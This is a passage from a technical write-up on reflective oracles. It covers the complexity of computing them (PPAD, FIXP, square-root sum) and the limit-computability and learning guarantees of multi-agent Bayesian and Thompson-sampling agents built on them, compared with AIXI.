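This probability is above 1/2 on average exactly when choosing 1 is better, so the oracle's answers to the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2) are reflective if and only if they form a Nash equilibrium. Solving finite oracle systems exactly is therefore at least as hard as finding exact equilibria of these games.

The relevant class of problems for approximate equilibria is PPAD. A typical PPAD problem concerns a huge network in which every node has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. We get one end of a path and a short program that finds any node's neighbours, and we have to find another end. Another end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. Researchers generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every PPAD problem, but proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP.

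Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in a game with three or more players is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Chen, Deng and Teng (2009) extended this to two players.

Finding ε-reflective answers for a finite list of machines is also in PPAD if a program can quickly calculate the machines' output probabilities. We look for a point that the map x → x + f(x) − p, with its values clipped to [0, 1], moves by at most a small δ. Yannakakis calls such a point a weak approximation, and finding one for a map of this kind is in PPAD. We then round each answer probability within δ of 0 or 1 to that value. If each machine makes at most B calls, rounding changes its output probabilities by at most Bδ, so the result is ε-reflective if δ ≤ ε/(B + 1).

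The problem is also PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1/2. No published source seems to state this, but it follows from a theorem of Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos (2022) about circuits whose wires have the value 0, 1 or "undetermined". Finding consistent values for such a circuit is PPAD-complete, even if its only gates are NOT, AND and "purify", which has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must equal it. If the input is undetermined, at least one output must be 0 or 1.

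We can replace each wire with a query, and count an answer probability strictly between 0 and 1 as undetermined. NOT and AND gates are machines that apply the operation to the oracle's answers, with threshold 1/2. For a purify gate, we use two machines that each query the oracle about the input 42 times. One outputs 1 if more than 14 answers are 1, and the other outputs 1 if more than 28 are. If the input's answer probability is at least 1/2, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the first machine outputs 1 with probability above 0.9, so a 0.4-reflective oracle has to answer 1 about it. Similarly, if the probability is at most 1/2, the oracle has to answer 0 about the second machine. For ε closer to 1/2, we need more queries.

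So 1/2 is the critical error for finite systems too, as it is for machines without a time limit.

Getting near an exact solution is harder. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010) introduced the class FIXP for problems that ask for a fixed point of a map built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. They proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium in games with three or more players is FIXP-complete. Provided again that the polynomials are quick to calculate, finding exact oracle answers for a finite list of machines is also in FIXP, because the map above uses only these operations.

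Etessami and Yannakakis also showed that getting near an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether √a₁ + … + √aₙ is greater than k for given whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and k. At the time, nobody knew whether this problem was even in NP. The difficulty is that sums of square roots can be extremely close to each other or to a whole number. For example, √10 + √11 and √5 + √18 differ by less than 0.0002.

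Their argument carries over to oracles, and we can build the machines directly. Choose m large enough that every aᵢ is below 4ᵐ, and let rᵢ = aᵢ/4ᵐ. Let Sᵢ be a machine that queries the oracle on (Sᵢ, 1 − rᵢ) twice, and outputs 0 if both answers are 1 and 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers 1 to this query with probability s, then Sᵢ outputs 1 with probability 1 − s². As in the earlier examples, this probability must equal the threshold 1 − rᵢ, so s = √rᵢ = √aᵢ/2ᵐ.

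Now let U be a machine that picks one of these n queries at random, asks it and outputs the reply. (We can add zeros to the list until n is a power of 2, so that coin flips are enough to pick a query.) U outputs 1 with probability

(√a₁ + … + √aₙ)/(n × 2ᵐ).

Given the query (U, k/(n × 2ᵐ)), an exact reflective oracle then returns 1 if the sum of the square roots is greater than k and 0 if it is less. An estimate of its probability of returning 1 that is accurate to within 1/3 is therefore enough to distinguish the two cases. An ε-reflective oracle may return either answer when the sum is close to k.

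This construction needs machines that make two calls. If every machine makes at most one call per run, the polynomials are linear and there is always a rational solution. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding exact fixed points of piecewise linear maps is in PPAD, so finding an exact solution for these machines is also in PPAD.

These results express complexity in terms of the length of an explicit list of machines. A C-reflective oracle covers a number of queries exponential in C, so even an algorithm that is fast relative to the length of the list would take time exponential in C to compute the whole oracle.

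## What limit-computability means for agents built on the oracle

An agent that chooses its actions by querying a limit-computable oracle is itself limit-computable. The search for a reflective oracle therefore produces, in the limit, policies for agents that predict one another. Leike et al. and Wyeth et al. prove that these policies are optimal or become nearly optimal, but an agent that stops the search at a finite stage keeps only part of these guarantees.

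At each step, an agent chooses an action from a finite set and receives a percept, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of actions and percepts so far. A policy gives each action a probability after each history. The value of a policy is the expected total of its future rewards, with a fixed discount that gives later rewards less weight, rescaled at every step to lie between 0 and 1.

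### Optimal play as a single query

Suppose an agent knows its environment and has two actions, α and β. Let V(hα) be the highest value it can achieve if it takes α after the history h. A machine with access to the oracle can compute V(hα) to any precision by looking m steps ahead, for a large enough m, taking the best action at each of the agent's turns and averaging over the percepts. The rewards after m steps add at most the remaining share of the discount.

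Finding the better action is harder, because no precision is enough to establish that two values are equal. Leike and colleagues solve this as Fallenstein and colleagues do for games, with a machine T that outputs 1 with probability

(V(hα) − V(hβ) + 1)/2.

The agent takes α if the oracle replies 1 to the query (T, h, 1/2) and β if it replies 0. If α and β have equal value, the reply may be random, but both actions are then optimal. A deterministic optimal policy also exists, but Leike and colleagues note that it typically can't be computed using the oracle.

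The agent therefore takes α with probability O(T, h, 1/2), so the search's current value for this query is also its current estimate of the policy.

When several agents interact, each agent's environment includes the others' policies, which in turn depend on its own. Wyeth and colleagues use Kleene's recursion theorem to write one machine per agent, each with the descriptions of all the machines. Each machine queries the oracle about the others instead of running them. Each resulting policy is a best response to the others after every history, even histories that never occur in play, so the policies form a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium. If the multi-agent environment is computable and the oracle is limit-computable, all of these policies are limit-computable.

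A game can have several equilibria, and the oracle's answers determine which one the agents play. Benya Fallenstein made this point in a 2014 comment, replying to a reader who asked whether bargaining problems get "outsourced" to the oracle.

### Agents that have to learn the game

The equilibrium result assumes that the agents know the game and one another's policies. A Bayesian agent that knows neither can start with a prior over all environments computable with the oracle. Its optimal policy is also computable with the oracle, but the agent may never learn to play well.

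Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, where agent 1 wins if the two actions are equal and agent 2 wins if they differ. Agent 1 repeats α, α, β forever and agent 2 always plays α, so agent 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and agent 2 wins 1/3. Each could do better by changing its policy, but its prior gives high probability to environments in which any deviation from its current policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. Neither agent deviates, so neither finds out that its belief is wrong.

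An agent that uses Thompson sampling explores more by picking an environment at random according to its current beliefs, following the optimal policy for that environment for a while, then picking again. If all agents do this, the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of the best response tends to 1 for every ε > 0. This holds in every computable multi-agent environment. The policies are limit-computable if the oracle is. Unlike the equilibrium result, this convergence result covers only histories that the agents encounter, because they can't learn about parts of the environment they never visit.

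The 2016 paper allows priors that can only be approximated from below. Wyeth and colleagues found that Thompson sampling seems to need a stronger condition, because the agent has to draw an environment from the prior. If the weights sum to less than 1, the draw can fail. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the completed weights might not sum to 1. Their theorem therefore requires weights that sum to 1 and are computable to any desired precision. This excludes the usual simplicity prior, but giving the ith machine weight 2⁻ⁱ meets the requirement, so limit-computable policies with this guarantee exist.

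### How ordinary AIXI compares

AIXI's prior covers all environments that can be approximated from below, including some that may stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter located AIXI's policies in the arithmetical hierarchy, and did the same for an agent that knows its environment.

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never stops | limit-computable | computable |
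| AIXI | Δ⁰₃, never computable | limit-computable |
| AIXI, with a value that counts only futures that never end | Δ⁰₄, can be Π⁰₂-hard | can be Π⁰₂-hard |
| Bayesian agent with a limit-computable reflective oracle | limit-computable | limit-computable |

For AIXI, the values of actions are limit-computable, so a program with a halting oracle can compute them to any precision. But it can't tell whether two actions have exactly the same value, and handling these ties raises the bound for the exact policy to Δ⁰₃. An agent that accepts a loss of ε can ignore ties, so its policy can be limit-computable (Δ⁰₂). For some universal machines, though, every policy within 1/9 of optimal can be used to solve the halting problem.

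Leike and Hutter also construct an environment, approximable from below, in which the optimal policy is Π⁰₂-hard and therefore not limit-computable. Their proof assumes that the agent always breaks ties in favor of α, but a small change to the proof, apparently unpublished, removes this assumption. Let P be a program with a halting oracle. The statement "P outputs 1" is Σ⁰₂, so it is true exactly when there is an i for which a computable test succeeds for all k. The same holds for "P outputs 0", with a different test.

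The environment shows the agent P's number and secretly picks i with probability 2⁻ⁱ. If the agent takes α, the environment searches for a k at which the test for "P outputs 0" fails. If it finds one, it gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise, it never produces another percept. If the agent takes β, the environment does the same with the test for "P outputs 1".

- If P outputs 0, the search after α fails for at least one i, so α is worth less than 1. Every search after β succeeds, so β is worth 1 and is the better action.
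- If P outputs 1, α is better for the same reason.
- If P outputs neither, both actions are worth 1.

An optimal policy therefore gives consistent guesses for programs that have a halting oracle. No program with a halting oracle can produce such guesses, by the same diagonal argument as for ordinary programs. So no optimal policy for this environment is limit-computable, however it breaks ties and even if it randomises.

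This result does not apply to the reflective agent, partly because the agent solves a different problem. If an environment would stop producing percepts, the oracle supplies the missing ones, and the agent maximises its rewards in the completed environment. If the environment never stops, the oracle adds nothing and the two problems are the same.

### Near-optimal play with a second player

For a single agent in a known computable environment, accepting a small loss makes the policy computable. With two agents, whether the policy is computable depends on when it has to be nearly optimal.

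If each policy only has to be nearly a best response at the start of the game, a program can find suitable policies without an oracle. It cuts the game off after enough steps that later rewards hardly matter, then searches a fine enough grid of policies until it finds a combination where no player can gain much by deviating.

But if the policies have to be nearly best responses after every history, no program can compute them for all computable games. There seems to be no published proof, but the following game is enough to show this. Two players see the same coin flips until the first head, and the number of flips selects an ordinary program M. The players then take turns choosing a bit, and the environment runs M for one more step each turn. While M is running, each player's choice earns a reward of 1 if it matches the next bit the other player chooses. When M outputs a bit b, the player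 whose turn it is earns 1 for choosing b, and there are no rewards for later choices. The reward for each choice arrives one step later, and each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's.

Suppose both policies are within 0.01 of a best response after every history, and M outputs b. The last player to move loses 1/4 of the rescaled value by choosing the wrong bit, so it chooses b with probability at least 0.96. The player before it expects this. Choosing the wrong bit reduces that player's chance of a match from at least 0.9 to at most 0.1, which lowers its value by at least 0.2. Its choice may also affect later rewards, but by less than 0.01. It therefore loses more than 0.19 by choosing the wrong bit, and does this with probability below 0.06. The same bound applies to each earlier move, however many there are, because the errors don't accumulate. The first player therefore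 chooses b with probability above 0.9.

If we could compute the policies, we could round the first player's probability to a bit and get a consistent guess for every M. No program can do this, so the policies are uncomputable. Allowing a small loss doesn't make the policies for this kind of equilibrium computable, just as allowing an error below 1/2 doesn't make a reflective oracle computable.

### What an agent at a finite stage inherits

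Both papers claim that computation can approximate their solution arbitrarily closely. This is justified for a fixed number of steps m, because there are only finitely many histories of up to m steps. For any δ > 0, the guesses for all action probabilities in these histories are therefore within δ of their limits from some stage of the search onwards.

Suppose n agents, each with two actions, use such a stage instead of the exact oracle. If we match the random choices as closely as possible, the probability that an agent's action at a given step differs from the one it would have taken with the exact oracle is at most δ. Over m steps, the probability that play differs from ideal play is at most nmδ. For two agents, 50 steps and δ = 0.0001, this bound is 1%. If each reward counts 10% less than the one before, rewards after step 50 make up about 0.5% of the total. If the exact policies are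 an equilibrium, no agent using the finite stage can then gain more than about 0.03 by changing its policy at the start.

In a known game, a program can check whether a stage is good enough in this sense by calculating each agent's value and its best possible response over the first m steps. But a program can also solve a known game without an oracle, by trying policies on a grid.

The stage can also be very late. With a 10% discount per step, about 35% of the value lies more than ten steps ahead. With two actions and two percepts, there are just over a million (4¹⁰) possible continuations of ten steps. If the better action pays off only after those ten steps, and T examines the continuations one at a time, T needs more than a million computation steps to find it. A table at a lower level can therefore recommend the wrong action with certainty and still pass every test. At level one million,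 there are about 2 to the power 10¹² possible tables.

The learning guarantee is asymptotic, so stopping the search at a fixed stage isn't enough. New histories lead to new queries, which may not be in the table at that stage. An agent could run the search for longer before each move, say for 10ᵗ steps before move t, but the theorems don't cover this agent because they assume the exact oracle is used at every move.

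No such schedule preserves the guarantee, by a standard diagonal argument. If a program can compute the schedule, it can compute the agent's policy. We can then build an environment that estimates the agent's action probabilities to within 0.05 after each history and gives a reward of 1 only for the action with the lower estimate. The agent earns each reward with probability at most 0.55, whereas a policy that always takes the rewarded action has value 1, so the agent always stays at least 0.45 below the optimum.

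This environment is computable, so Thompson sampling with the exact oracle learns to play well in it. The environment can't simulate that agent, because the agent's policy is uncomputable. The agent's convergence guarantee for all computable environments therefore can't hold for any computable approximation to it. Leike and Hutter use a similar environment to show that AIXI is uncomputable.

The environment has to simulate the agent, including its search, before each reward. A computable agent might still have a guarantee for environments that have much less computing time than it does. The time-limited oracles of *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* are a possible basis for such an agent.

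### Agents that run the search separately

The theorems about several agents also assume that all the agents use the same oracle. If each agent runs its own search, their programs must therefore converge to the same oracle. Leike and colleagues leave open choices such as the order of the queries, the starting table and which extension to try first, so two programs can both follow the published description and converge to different oracles.

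Suppose two agents repeatedly choose 0 or 1 and each earns 1 if the choices are equal. Both choosing 0 and both choosing 1 are equilibria, and we can restrict the search to produce a limit-computable oracle for either. If one agent uses an oracle for the first equilibrium and the other uses an oracle for the second, one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, so they never earn anything, even though each plays a best response to what its oracle predicts.

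Agents that learn from experience could notice the mismatch. But the theorems only guarantee that an agent learns to predict other agents whose policies are computable with its own oracle, and the only policies computable with both of two different oracles may be those computable without any oracle.

Agents with the same list of queries and the same search order converge to the same oracle, but they may still disagree if they are at different stages of the search. For the earlier machine that outputs 1 after exactly ten steps, the search may start with the value 0 and only later settle near 1, so an agent at an early stage and one at a late stage would make opposite predictions. To guarantee identical tables at a finite time, the agents must also be at the same stage.

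However, the agents must not share their random numbers. In matching pennies, each agent should choose each action with probability 1/2, independently of the other. If both used the same coin flips, their actions would always match, and agent 1 would win every round.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that people share an oracle. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within a single mind. They think the assumption is sensible for an agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. The environment doesn't have to use the oracle itself, because the convergence results should still hold as long as its behaviour is computable with the agent's oracle. Every computable environment meets this condition, whichever reflective oracle the agent uses.

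### Whether limit-computability is the right standard

Jan Leike has argued that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, because an ideal that ordinary computers can't approximate is useless in practice. The reflective agents meet this standard, but the exact version of AIXI in general does not.

In early forum discussions of reflective oracles, before the 2016 theorem, one participant expressed a similar view. They cared little about how long an approximation takes to converge, but thought anything beyond limit-computability was difficult to connect with reality. Reflective oracles were a worrying example, since a result about an uncomputable ideal might have no counterpart among agents that can be approximated.

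The reply was that the important line is lower, between problems for which a program halts with the answer and all other problems. A limit computation gives the right answer if we run it for enough steps, but we don't know how many that is. One level up, at Δ⁰₃, we need two large numbers, and how large the second must be depends on the first. On this view, there is little difference between not knowing one number and not knowing two.

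With one unknown number, a program that keeps running eventually gets close to the right answers on any finite set of histories and stays close. With two, it would need a rule for increasing both numbers together. If a computable rule always worked, it would give a single convergent sequence of guesses, and the problem would be limit-computable after all.

An unknown waiting time matters a great deal for an agent that has to act, because no computable schedule preserves the learning guarantee.

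According to the reply, some version of the oracle would probably be limit-computable, but a version of AIXI based on it probably would not. The 2016 results confirmed that such an oracle exists and went further than the reply predicted, because the Bayesian agent's optimal policy is limit-computable too. In the reply, the oracle was meant to define perfect Bayesian reasoning about equally powerful agents, as a guide to how limited agents might reason about one another. Real agents were not expected to compute it.

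*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the oracle in much the same way. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, and reflective oracles ensure that the agents' hypotheses include worlds containing other agents of the same kind. The paper calls these agents idealized and presents them as a potential "gold standard" for multi-agent learning. It compares them to foundation models, practical systems that also predict actions and percepts together but learn to do so from data, without searching for an oracle.
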